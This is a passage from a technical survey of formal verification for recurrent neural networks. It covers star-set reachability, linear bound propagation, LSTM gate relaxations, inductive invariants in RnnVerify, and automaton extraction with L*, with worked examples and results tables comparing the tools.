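An alternative is to compute the set of states the network can reach, one step at a time. Tran and colleagues extended a method of this kind, based on star sets, to recurrent networks in 2023. A star set consists of all points

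$$c + V\alpha \quad \text{with} \quad P\alpha \le q,$$

where $c$ is a centre, the columns of $V$ are directions, and the linear constraints $P\alpha \le q$ limit how far a point can move along them. A weighted sum turns one star into another without any error. Multiplying by $H$ and adding the bias changes $c$ to $Hc + b$ and $V$ to $HV$, and the constraints on $\alpha$ stay the same. Each new input adds entries to $\alpha$.

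This removes the error that made intervals useless in the rotating two-neuron example, because a star can describe a tilted square exactly.

At an unstable ReLU, an exact method splits the star in two. It adds the constraint $z \ge 0$ to one half and leaves the neuron's value unchanged there, and it adds $z \le 0$ to the other half and sets the value to zero. For example, the one-neuron network $v_t = \max(0, v_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs between −3 and 3, has two stars after the first step: $v_1 = x_1$ for $x_1$ between 0 and 3, and $v_1 = 0$ for $x_1$ between −3 and 0. Both split again at the second step, giving four. With $n$ neurons that are unstable at every one of $t$ steps, there can be up to $2^{nt}$ stars, the same worst case as for branch and bound.

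NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, can compute either exact stars or, without splitting, larger stars that enclose the true set. Ladner and colleagues list recurrent networks among the types it supports. Since $\alpha$ contains the inputs, NNV's exact analysis can also construct the complete set of inputs that lead to a forbidden output, whereas an integer program returns one such counterexample at a time.

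### Linear bounds through time

The switches make the integer program slow to solve. If each $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the four ReLU constraints no longer determine $y$, but they still confine $(z, y)$ to a triangle in which $y$ is at least 0, at least $z$, and at most $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. This last bound is the upper line of the linear relaxation described earlier. Linear bound propagation simplifies the problem further by keeping one lower and one upper line for each neuron, so it needs only matrix multiplications.

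Take a network that runs for two steps. Write $z_t = W x_t + H h_{t-1} + b$ for the sums at step $t$, and let the output be $y = c^\top h_2 + d$. The verifier first computes a range for every neuron's sum, which gives it the two lines. To bound $y$ from above, it replaces each neuron in $h_2$ with one of its lines. If the neuron's coefficient in $c$ is positive, a larger value raises $y$, so the upper line is the safe choice. If the coefficient is negative, the lower line is. Put the chosen slopes in a diagonal matrix $D_2$ and the chosen intercepts in a vector $e_2$. Then

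$$y \;\le\; c^\top (D_2 z_2 + e_2) + d \;=\; c^\top D_2 H\, h_1 + c^\top D_2 W x_2 + c^\top (D_2 b + e_2) + d.$$

Now $h_1$ is the only nonlinear part left, and its coefficients are $g^\top = c^\top D_2 H$. The verifier chooses lines for the first step according to the signs in $g$, which may differ from those in $c$. Since $h_0 = 0$, the result is

$$y \;\le\; g^\top D_1 W x_1 + c^\top D_2 W x_2 + k,$$

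where $k$ collects the constants. This is a linear function of the inputs, so its maximum is easy to find. If every input number may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the maximum is the function's value at the original input plus $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For a lower bound on $y$, the verifier chooses the opposite lines. Longer sequences only need more substitutions.

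A small example shows the gain over interval arithmetic. One neuron keeps a running total $s_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_{t-1} + x_t)$, and another stores the previous total, $p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_{t-1})$. The output $y_t = s_t - p_t$ is the latest change in the total. If every input is between −1 and 1, the total can't rise by more than 1 in one step, so $y_2 \le 1$. Interval arithmetic puts $s_2$ in [0, 2] and $p_2$ in [0, 1], so it proves only $y_2 \le 2$.

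For backward substitution, the sum of the neuron $s_2$ ranges from −1 to 2, so its upper line is $\tfrac23 z + \tfrac23$. The neuron $p_2$ is stable and equals $s_1$. Therefore

$$y_2 \;\le\; \tfrac23 (s_1 + x_2) + \tfrac23 - s_1 \;=\; \tfrac23 x_2 - \tfrac13 s_1 + \tfrac23.$$

The two occurrences of $s_1$ have partly cancelled, which can't happen with separate intervals. The remaining coefficient is negative, so we replace $s_1$ with its lower line, $\tfrac12 x_1$. This gives $y_2 \le \tfrac23 x_2 - \tfrac16 x_1 + \tfrac23$, so $y_2$ is at most 1.5. If we used the upper line instead, the upper bound at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$ would be −1/6, which is wrong because the true output is 0.

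Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU, so the slope of $\tfrac12$ was a choice. Using a slope of 0 here lowers the bound from 1.5 to 4/3.

POPQORN (2019) was the first tool to apply this method to recurrent networks, according to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that POPQORN can handle only a limited number of neurons and that its bounds may be very loose. Later work has mostly tried to improve the approximation of LSTM gates or to split some neurons.

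### Tighter planes for LSTM gates

An LSTM multiplies a sigmoid by a tanh or by a stored value. The graph of such a product is a curved surface over a rectangle, so the verifier needs one plane below it and one above. Unlike an interval, a plane reflects how the product depends on both factors. The verifier can then substitute backwards as before.

Cert-RNN (2021) derives bounds for these products case by case. It represents sets of states as zonotopes, in which each value is a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms. Two neurons that depend on the same input share a term, so the verifier doesn't treat them as independent.

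PROVER, the tool that verified the speech-recognition LSTM mentioned earlier, finds its planes by optimisation. For the upper plane, it samples points on the surface and solves a linear program for the plane that stays above all of them with the smallest total gap. The surface could still rise above the plane between samples, so PROVER checks for this and shifts the plane if necessary. It finds the lower plane in the same way.

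Lin and colleagues criticise PROVER for choosing the two planes separately. Their tool, DeepPrism, chooses them together. The solid between the planes is a rectangular prism with slanted ends, and DeepPrism minimises a weighted sum of two quantities. The first is the prism's height at its centre, which determines its volume. The second measures how far the heights at the corners differ from the height at the centre, and stands in for the surface area.

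But their explanation of the improvement doesn't seem right. The average height of a plane over a rectangle equals its height at the centre, so with enough sample points, PROVER's total gap measures the same volume. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures converge. DeepPrism's objective and constraints also don't link the upper plane to the lower one, so solving for both together gives the same planes as solving for each separately. The real difference is the second term in DeepPrism's objective, which favours flatter planes. A flatter plane can give a better bound even if the gap is larger, because backward substitution multiplies the slopes through every earlier step. The flat lower line also gave the better bound in the running-total example.

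DeepPrism did much better than PROVER on images. Lin and colleagues cut handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into four or seven slices and fed them to an LSTM one slice at a time. With 32 hidden neurons, four slices and a perturbation of 0.012, PROVER certified 45% of the images and DeepPrism 83%. With seven slices, PROVER certified 14% and DeepPrism 53%. With three stacked LSTM layers and four slices, they certified 25% and 59% respectively.

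DeepPrism and PROVER performed almost equally well on speech. At the loudest disturbance in the spoken-digit test, DeepPrism certified 72% of the recordings and PROVER 70%. At the loudest disturbance in the Google Speech Commands test, each certified 3%. Lin and colleagues also ran RNN-Guard, a zonotope-based verifier from 2023. Its reported percentages are the same for spoken digits as for film reviews (51, 39, 27, 11 and 0), which suggests a copying error, so the comparison with RNN-Guard on those two datasets is unreliable.

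Both PROVER and DeepPrism can also use several planes for each product. They divide the rectangle, compute a plane for each part, and use gradient descent to find the weighted average of the planes that proves the most. If each plane is valid over the whole rectangle, any weighted average of them is too. On a two-layer LSTM with a perturbation of 0.020, dividing the rectangle into two triangles let DeepPrism certify 18% of the images. With four rectangles it certified 54%, and with sixteen it certified 64% but took nearly three times as long as with two triangles. At 0.005, it certified 97% with every division, so the finer ones only took longer. Lin and colleagues find little difference between PROVER and DeepPrism when both use several planes, so DeepPrism's large lead applies mainly to the faster version with one pair of planes.

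### Splitting selected neurons

A verifier can also split unstable neurons as branch and bound does, but only the few that seem to matter most. Lin and Hong's method starts from POPQORN's bounds. If these don't certify the input, it estimates how much each unstable neuron contributes to the score of the original class. The estimate uses SHAP, a technique for dividing a network's output among the values that produced it. The method then splits the top five neurons in order of time step. After each split, it recomputes the bounds for all later steps in both branches, and it certifies the input only if every branch passes.

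Lin and Hong illustrate this with invented numbers. At first, the lowest possible score of the correct class is 0.18 and the highest possible score of a rival is 0.21, so the bounds don't prove anything. After the method splits one neuron at the first step, these bounds become 0.23 and 0.19 in one branch and 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The correct class now always scores higher than the rival in both branches, so the method doesn't need to split a second unstable neuron.

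Errors in the earliest steps usually do the most harm, but splitting those steps first isn't always best. In the running-total example, splitting $s_1$ lowers the bound from 1.5 to 4/3, while splitting $s_2$ lowers it to 1, the exact answer. If the sum $x_2 + s_1$ is positive, the output is $x_2 + s_1 - s_1 = x_2$, which is at most 1. If the sum is negative, the output is $-s_1$, which is at most 1/2 by the lower line for $s_1$.

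With tanh and sigmoid, the upper and lower lines still don't match the function exactly in either half, and zero may not be the best place to split. For the LSTM tests, the method instead chooses the split point that minimises the total area between the lines in the two halves.

The experiments raised the allowed change from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. For each sample, they tested whether splitting could certify it at the first value where the plain bounds failed. For ReLU networks with 64 neurons on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), splitting certified 32 of 50 samples with 8 time steps, 26 with 12, and 12 each with 24 and 32. For tanh networks of the same size, the numbers were 30, 15, 11 and 4. The longest sequences were pen strokes of handwritten digits with 45 steps, where splitting certified 3 of 50 samples for ReLU networks with 64 neurons. For LSTMs with 32 neurons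 and 7 steps, it certified 8 of 50.

A recovery can be a small improvement, since it shows that the certified radius has grown by at least one step of the sweep (0.001), but not how much further it could grow. The experiments compare SHAP-guided splitting only with no splitting. Without a comparison to a simpler rule, such as splitting the neurons with the widest ranges, it is unclear how much the SHAP ranking helps.

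### Bounding sensitivity

All of the methods so far examine one set of inputs at a time, whereas a Lipschitz constant covers every input at once. It is a number $L$ such that changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than $L$ times that distance. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) computes an upper bound on $L$ for an unrolled network. The input includes the initial state, because control systems often restart their models from an inexact estimate of it.

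Their method, RNN-SDP, uses only the fact that the slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1. If a neuron's sum changes by $\Delta z$, its output changes by some $\Delta h$ between 0 and $\Delta z$, so $\Delta h\,(\Delta z - \Delta h) \ge 0$. For the one-neuron function $y = 3\tanh(2x)$, we have $\Delta z = 2\Delta x$ and $\Delta y = 3\Delta h$. Subtracting 18 times this inequality's left side from $36\,\Delta x^2 - 9\,\Delta h^2$ leaves a perfect square:

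$$36\,\Delta x^2 - 9\,\Delta h^2 - 18\,\Delta h\,(2\Delta x - \Delta h) = (6\,\Delta x - 3\,\Delta h)^2 \ge 0.$$

It follows that $9\,\Delta h^2 \le 36\,\Delta x^2$, so the output never changes by more than 6 times the change in the input. No smaller constant works, because the slope at zero is 6.

The factor 18 was chosen to make this work. An unrolled network has one such inequality for each neuron at each step, and RNN-SDP has to find a factor for each inequality. It uses a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, to find the factors that prove the smallest $L$. Each program bounds only the final output, so bounding the output at every step of a sequence takes a separate program for each length up to the horizon.

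Hamelbeck and Schiffer tested this on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in a simulated system of three tanks. They compared the bound with the highest sensitivity that a gradient search could find. The bound was less than 1% above the search result for one step and about 30% above it for long sequences, up to 100 steps. The true maximum lies between the two values, so the bound is at most about 30% too high. Ten million random tests found much lower values than the gradient search, and the difference increased with sequence length, so relying on random tests would make the networks seem safer than they are.

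These results depend on how the networks were trained. Training continued until the largest factor by which $H$ can stretch a vector was below 1, so the influence of old states fades. Without a condition like this, $L$ might grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

The distance in the definition of $L$ also covers the whole sequence. If the input vector at each of 100 steps may move by a distance of 0.01, the sequence as a whole may move by $0.01 \cdot \sqrt{100} = 0.1$. A per-step guarantee therefore gets weaker with length even if $L$ stays constant.

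### Comparing the reported results

The table below lists representative results, which can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures. "Certified" means the share of inputs proved robust at one fixed disturbance. "Recovered" counts only samples on which a weaker method had just failed, at a disturbance that differs from sample to sample.

| Source | Method | Network | Steps | Allowed change | Result | Time |
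|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | RNSVerify, input on demand | 16 ReLU neurons | 1–8 | Range of starting states | 32 of 32 queries decided | Up to 32 s per query |
| Lin and colleagues | PROVER, one pair of planes | LSTM, 32 neurons | 4 | 0.012 per number | 45% certified | 1.47, no unit |
| Lin and colleagues | DeepPrism, one pair of planes | LSTM, 32 neurons | 4 | 0.012 per number | 83% certified | 1.79, no unit |
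| Lin and colleagues | DeepPrism, one pair of planes | LSTM, 32 neurons | 7 | 0.012 per number | 53% certified | 3.03, no unit |
| Lin and Hong | Splitting | 64 ReLU neurons | 8 | Varies, Euclidean distance per step | 32 of 50 recovered | Longer than without splitting |
| Lin and Hong | Splitting | 64 ReLU neurons | 32 | Varies, Euclidean distance per step | 12 of 50 recovered | Longer than without splitting |
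| Hamelbeck and Schiffer | RNN-SDP | tanh, size not stated | 1–100 | Any | Bound from under 1% to about 30% above search result | Not stated |

Even equal values of $\varepsilon$ can allow very different changes to the input. In the DeepPrism tests, every input number may change by up to $\varepsilon$ at the same time. Lin and Hong limit the Euclidean distance to $\varepsilon$, so the more one pixel changes, the less the others can. A quarter of a 28 × 28 image has 196 pixels. If each of them changes by 0.012, the Euclidean distance is $0.012 \cdot \sqrt{196} = 0.168$, which is more than the largest $\varepsilon$ in Lin and Hong's tests.

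With four slices and one layer, DeepPrism certified 83% of the images for an LSTM with 32 neurons and 93% for one with 128. More neurons usually make verification harder, but the two networks were trained separately, and the larger one may be more robust.

### What the standard tools support

Most of these methods exist as research prototypes. The annual verification competition tests the more general tools, but there is no clear sign that it tested them on recurrent networks in 2026. In the competition report, Ladner and colleagues give the architecture for 26 of the 30 scored benchmarks, and none of these is recurrent. Of the four without a stated architecture, two are variants of ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that were originally feed-forward. The other two concern adaptive cruise control and "smart turn".

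Some benchmarks involve sequences, but the networks receive them as fixed-size inputs. One uses convolutional networks to estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from a fixed window of sensor readings. Another classifies sentences, but a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which the benchmark reduces to 30 numbers. The network being verified takes these numbers as input and has only two layers.

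According to their teams, three of the thirteen competing tools support recurrent networks: α,β-CROWN (first place), PyRAT (third) and NNV (fifth). PyRAT uses zonotopes and NNV uses star sets. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It adjusts the slopes of its bounding lines by gradient ascent, so in the running-total example it could find the flat lower line that improves the bound to 4/3. It also uses the condition from each split when it computes the bounds for that branch.

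A recurrent benchmark with a fixed horizon would be easy to add, since anyone could submit an unrolled network in the existing format. The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, may offer a more compact alternative. It was meant to express properties that involve several applications of the same network, and a recurrent network applies the same update repeatedly, passing its state from each step to the next.

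## What can be proved for sequences of any length?

An inductive invariant can cover any number of time steps and, unlike unrolling, doesn't have to require more computation as the number of steps grows. But Jacoby and colleagues point out that finding a suitable invariant is undecidable in general, so verifiers only look for invariants of a chosen form. Their tool, RnnVerify, looks for bounds that grow in proportion to time. Other methods look for a fixed set of states that the network never leaves, or replace the network with a finite automaton, which is much easier to check.

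### A feed-forward network for a single step

RnnVerify first builds a snapshot network, a feed-forward network for a single time step in which the stored state is an ordinary input. The one-neuron network $v_t = \max(0, v_{t-1} + x_t)$ becomes

$$v = \max(0,\; m + x),$$

where the new input $m$ stands for the stored value. The time step $t$ becomes an input too. No neuron uses it, but conditions on the inputs can then refer to time. The snapshot network is only one neuron larger than the original, whatever the horizon.

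If $m$ could take any value, the output could be arbitrarily large, so RnnVerify adds a bound on $m$. At step $t$, $m$ is the neuron's value from step $t-1$, so the earlier invariant $v_t \le 3t$ becomes $m \le 3(t-1)$. Suppose again that every input is between −3 and 3, and the claim is that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The proof takes three checks. The first two, as in the earlier proof, are that the bound holds at the first step, and that if it holds for $m$ at one step, it holds for $v$, which becomes $m$ at the next. The third is that if $m \le 3(t-1)$ and $t \le 5$, then $v \le 12 + 3 = 15$, so the output is below 16.

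The second and third checks are ordinary verification queries about the snapshot network, and RnnVerify passes them to Marabou, an existing verifier for feed-forward networks. If both are unsatisfiable, the property holds for the recurrent network.

A satisfiable answer to the third query leaves the property undecided. For example, $m \le 3.5(t-1)$ is also inductive, but it allows a stored value of 14 at the fifth step, and an input of 3 then gives 17. The real network can't store more than 12 at that step, so this counterexample never occurs.

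For a single neuron, RnnVerify finds the slope of the bound by binary search. If the search starts with slopes between −100 and 100, the first candidate is the midpoint, 0. It fails the second check because an input of 3 raises the stored value above zero. The next four candidates (50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25) pass the second check but give bounds too weak for the third. The sixth, 3.125, passes both, since $3.125 \cdot 4 + 3 = 15.5$. Any slope from 3 up to just under 3.25 would work.

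### Bounding several stored values together

In a layer with several neurons, each stored value can affect all the others, so the proof of one bound may depend on the rest. A two-neuron example, adapted from Jacoby and colleagues, has the updates

$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1} + q_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(-p_{t-1} + q_{t-1} + x_t),$$

with inputs between −3 and 3 and a horizon of three steps. Suppose the candidate slopes are 8 for $p$ and 0 for $q$. The bound on $p$ passes, because $8(t-1) + 0 + 3 \le 8t$. The bound on $q$ fails, because an input of 3 makes $q$ equal to 3 at the first step.

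Raising the slope of $q$ to 3 repairs its bound, but the proof for $p$ assumed that $q$ was always zero. At the third step, the bounds now allow $p$ to reach $8 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 2 + 3 = 25$, while its own bound is 24. The slope of $p$ therefore has to rise to 9. (The original example raises the slope of $q$ only to 2. That is too low for $q$, and it wouldn't break the bound on $p$ within three steps.)

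RnnVerify avoids this back-and-forth by using a mixed-integer program to choose all the slopes in a layer at once. The slopes are the unknowns, and the constraints require every bound to carry over to the next step. With slopes $a$ for $p$ and $b$ for $q$, the constraints on the upper bounds in the example come down to

$$3 + (a + b)(t-1) \le a\,t, \qquad 3 + b(t-1) \le b\,t \qquad \text{for } t = 1, 2, 3.$$

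The solver minimises the total gap between the upper and lower bounds, which here gives $b = 3$ and $a = 9$. If no slopes satisfy the constraints, the solver reports that none exist. If the slopes are valid but too weak to prove the property, RnnVerify adds constraints that tighten them slightly and solves the program again.

This program does grow with the horizon, because it contains constraints for every step. But it describes only one layer at a time, while unrolling copies the whole network. Jacoby and colleagues report that the program was never the bottleneck. RnnVerify also checks the proposed bounds with Marabou, so an error in the program can waste time but can't produce a false proof.

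When the stored values are in different layers, RnnVerify starts with the layer nearest the input and uses its bounds to prove the next layer's bounds. The appendix illustrates this with an example that doesn't work. The neuron $v$ from before feeds a second neuron, $w_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_{t-1} + v_t)$, and the claim is that $w$ stays below 60 for five steps. This is true, because $w_5$ is at most $3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45$. The proposed bound on the stored value of $w$ is $9(t-1)$, which is also true at all five steps.

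However, this bound isn't inductive. At step 4 it allows a stored value of 27, and the first neuron can add 12, giving 39, which is more than the 36 allowed at step 5. The smallest slope that passes the check is 12, and the output could then be as high as $12 \cdot 4 + 15 = 63$. So no bound of this form can prove the claim, given only the linear bound on $v$. A quadratic bound, $3t(t-1)/2$, is inductive and limits the output to exactly 45. Jacoby and colleagues chose linear bounds because most feed-forward verifiers accept linear conditions, and they name more expressive bounds as future work.

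### What RnnVerify proved

On a small network with one hidden layer, RnnVerify solved a 180-step query in 2.5 seconds. RNSVerify, which unrolls the network, ran out of time after 24 hours.

The main experiment used the speaker-recognition networks described earlier. Jacoby and colleagues tested six of them on 25 input vectors at every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%) and left the other 931 undecided. The median time was 5.4 seconds and the longest was 95 minutes. Marabou's checks that the bounds were inductive took 85% of the total time.

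Each network has about 220 neurons, but most are in ordinary feed-forward layers, and no layer has more than eight stored values. The table shows how many of the 25 queries RnnVerify proved at four of the 19 horizons, and its total over all 19.

| Stored values, by layer | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All horizons (of 475) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
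| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Half of the proofs come from the two networks with two stored values per layer. With eight stored values in one layer, the number of proofs falls from 25 at two steps to 5 at three steps and 2 at four. The 67% is therefore weak evidence about larger recurrent layers. The inputs were also simpler than real speech, because the original vector was the same at every step and only the disturbance could vary.

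### Why a growing bound still depends on the horizon

RnnVerify's running time depends much less on the horizon than unrolling's does, but what it can prove still depends on the horizon. The bound $v_t \le 3t$ holds at every step, but it guarantees that the output stays below 16 only for the first five. In that example the bound is exact, and the property does fail at the sixth step.

Often the bound grows although the network's values don't. Suppose the neuron forgets half of its stored value at each step:

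$$v_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5\,v_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad -3 \le x_t \le 3.$$

Its value never exceeds 6. But it can already reach 3 at the first step, so a bound of the form $m \le \alpha(t-1)$ needs a slope of at least 3. With that slope, we can prove from the snapshot network only that the output is at most $1.5(t-1) + 3$. This proves that the output stays below 16 for nine steps, but at the tenth the bound is 16.5. Jacoby and colleagues explain the falling numbers in their results the same way: the linear bounds loosen with time, while the neurons' values usually don't increase much.

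In a layer with several stored values, even the slopes can depend on the number of steps. In the example with $p$ and $q$, the slope of $p$ must be at least three times the number of steps, so at least 9 for three steps and at least 60 for twenty.

### Sets that the network never leaves

A proof for sequences of any length needs a bound that doesn't grow. For the forgetting neuron, the interval [0, 6] works. If the stored value is at most 6, the next one is at most $0.5 \cdot 6 + 3 = 6$. The neuron starts at 0, so its value stays in the interval however long the sequence is.

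With several neurons, the shape of the set matters as well as its size. The rotating two-neuron network from the discussion of approximation errors turns its set of possible states by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks it by 15 percent. A small regular octagon around the point (5, 5) is an invariant, because the turn maps it onto itself and the shrinking then puts it inside the original. An upright square around the same point is not, because the corners of the turned square stick out of the original even after the shrinking.

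In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020) search for invariants among polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. They start with a polytope of states that the network can reach, and compute all the states that one more step can produce. If these lie inside the polytope, it is an invariant. Otherwise they move its faces outwards until it contains the new states, and test again. If the polytope becomes so large that it might lead to a forbidden output, they discard it, advance the original states by one exact step, and try again.

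This search may never end. For the forgetting neuron, the interval [0, 3] grows to [0, 4.5], then to [0, 5.25], and keeps growing towards [0, 6] without reaching it. Standard techniques can force the search to stop by enlarging the set faster, for example by dropping some of its faces, but the resulting set may be too large to prove anything.

The experiments use a task from neuroscience in which a person watches dots that move randomly but tend to drift left or right, then looks to one side to report the direction. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with seven stored values on a version of this task that lasts 110 steps. The network receives no stimulus for the first 10 steps, then a noisy signal for 50 steps, positive for one direction and negative for the other. It must give its answer during the last 50. Neuroscientists use such networks to model how people make decisions.

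One property is that the network always gives the matching answer if the signal stays within a given range on one side of zero. Zhang and colleagues tested this for 30 ranges, with a limit of 100 minutes each, and compared their methods with NNV, the verifier based on star sets. Interval arithmetic alone settled 19 of the ranges.

| Method | Easy ranges (19) | Hard positive ranges (8) | Hard negative ranges (3) | All (30) |
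|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polytopes | 19 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
| NNV, exact | 16 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| NNV, approximate | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

Invariants helped most on the hard positive ranges, where the exact method splits the states into more and more polytopes. Once a polytope is inside an invariant, the method no longer has to follow it. On the hard negative ranges, the polytopes themselves became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within 15 steps. NNV needed only half a second for each of these ranges, because it uses star sets, which don't list their faces.

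A second property is that a single strong signal in the wrong direction can't change the answer. For this property, NNV's exact method solved 29 of 48 cases and the invariant method solved 23. The paper also reports that each method solved four cases the other didn't, which can't be right because the totals would then be equal.

An invariant of this kind applies only while the conditions on the input stay the same, so the signal phase and the answer phase need separate invariants. Within a phase, an invariant would hold for 5,000 steps as well as for 50. The proofs also rely on rounded arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues believe the rounding errors are insignificant but haven't proved it. Spacer, a general verification tool that computes exactly, took more than 20 hours on variants of the first property.

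### Invariants for controllers

Control engineers have long used a related idea, the Lyapunov function. It assigns each state a number that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. The states whose number is below a chosen level form a set that the system never leaves. For the rotating network, the distance from (5, 5) is a Lyapunov function as long as both neurons stay active, so every small disc around that point is an invariant.

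*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) uses semidefinite programming to search for Lyapunov functions, and extends an existing method to controllers that contain recurrent networks. One of its optimisation problems tests whether the system comes to rest from every state in a set already known to be invariant. Passing this test does not guarantee safety, because the system can pass through a forbidden state on its way to rest unless the invariant set excludes that state.

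According to *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), recent work on recurrent networks in control loops has focused on stability. The paper computes the states such a loop can reach and the starting states from which it can reach a given target.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* addresses safety over runs of any length for agents with ReLU networks. The system's state consists of the environment's state and the hidden states of all the agents, so an invariant has to cover them together. The paper also searches for "lassos", runs that eventually return to an earlier state. A lasso can repeat forever, so one that never visits the target is a finite counterexample to the claim that the agent eventually reaches it. Because the problem is undecidable, some systems will yield neither an invariant that proves the property nor a lasso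 that refutes it.

### Replacing the network with an automaton

If the inputs are symbols from a finite alphabet, a verifier can try to replace the network with a finite automaton. An automaton has finitely many states, so a standard algorithm can check it against a specification for strings of every length. The result applies to the network only to the extent that the automaton matches it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, build the automaton with L\*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a particular string, which can easily be answered by running the network. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same strings as the network and, if not, requests a string on which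 they differ. No algorithm can answer equivalence queries for every recurrent network, so Weiss and colleagues approximate the answers.

The method divides the network's hidden states into regions, starting with just one, and treats each region as a single state. This gives a second, rougher automaton to compare with the one from L\*. Suppose two strings lead the network into the same region but lead the L\* automaton into different states. Then the L\* automaton accepts some continuation after one string and rejects it after the other. The method runs the network on both strings with that continuation added. If the network disagrees with the L\* automaton on either extended string, that string is a counterexample, and L\* uses it to correct the automaton. Otherwise the region was too coarse, and the method splits it.

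Earlier methods divided the hidden states into regions in advance. With 50 stored values, even two intervals per value give $2^{50}$ regions, and Weiss and colleagues found that one such method often produced more than 60,000 states without finishing. Their own method splits a region only when the network's behavior makes it necessary. They trained 54 networks on small random automata and recovered the exact automaton that generated the training data in 36 cases.

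Every counterexample this method finds is a string on which the network and the automaton actually disagree. Someone then has to check the string against the intended rule to see which of them is wrong. In one test, an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses had reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

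If the method finds no more counterexamples, the two automata agree, but both may differ from the network. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly. For networks with complicated behaviour, the method often doesn't finish. After three minutes on the email network, L\* had proposed an automaton with 134 states whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance.

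### Checking the property during extraction

A verifier can find a violation without an accurate copy of the whole network. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) therefore checks the property each time L\* proposes an automaton. The specification is also an automaton, which describes the allowed strings, and the network violates it by accepting any other string.

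If the proposed automaton accepts a forbidden string, the method runs the network on that string. If the network also accepts it, the network violates the property and the search ends. If the network rejects it, L\* uses the string to correct the automaton. When the proposed automaton accepts only allowed strings, the method tests random strings, looking for one that the network accepts and the automaton rejects. If it finds one, L\* continues. Otherwise, the method reports "property satisfied".

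A pass gives a statistical guarantee that, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, a randomly drawn string violates the property with probability less than $\varepsilon$. In the experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.0005. With these values, the first random test takes about 16,600 strings, and each later test takes more to keep the overall risk of a false pass below $\gamma$.

The guarantee also depends on how the method draws the strings. After each letter, the method ends the string with a fixed probability, so very long strings are rare. If that probability is 1%, only about 4 strings in 100,000 have 1,000 letters or more. A network could misclassify all of these and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore almost no evidence of accuracy on the longest strings, even though the method doesn't limit string length.

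Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared three methods on 30 LSTM networks and 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes per run.

| Method | Violations found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Check during extraction | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

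Checking during extraction was fastest, and its counterexamples were about a tenth as long as those from random testing. But random testing found more violations, 122 in total. Given that total, the network must have violated at least 13 of the 29 specifications for which the property-directed method found nothing. When it missed violations, the method either ran out of time or reported "property satisfied" for a network with rare errors.

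The automaton can also show that a single mistake is part of a pattern. One network wrongly accepted the string *abcee*. The letters *abce* form a loop in the extracted automaton, and Khmelnitsky and colleagues found that the network made the same mistake for every number of repetitions of those letters up to 100. They found patterns like this for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. Each repetition they ran is a real counterexample, but the loop is in the automaton, so it doesn't prove that the network fails for every number of repetitions.

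Like the method of Weiss and colleagues, this one may never stop, because some networks recognise languages that no finite automaton can describe, such as the set of strings with correctly balanced brackets.

### Estimating how often a violation occurs

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that invariants are often too conservative for agents that learn by trial and error. A box around the hidden states also contains combinations of values that no real history could produce, so a violation found only among those combinations is a false alarm. They add that earlier methods for extracting automata from such agents divide the hidden states into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in the hidden state.

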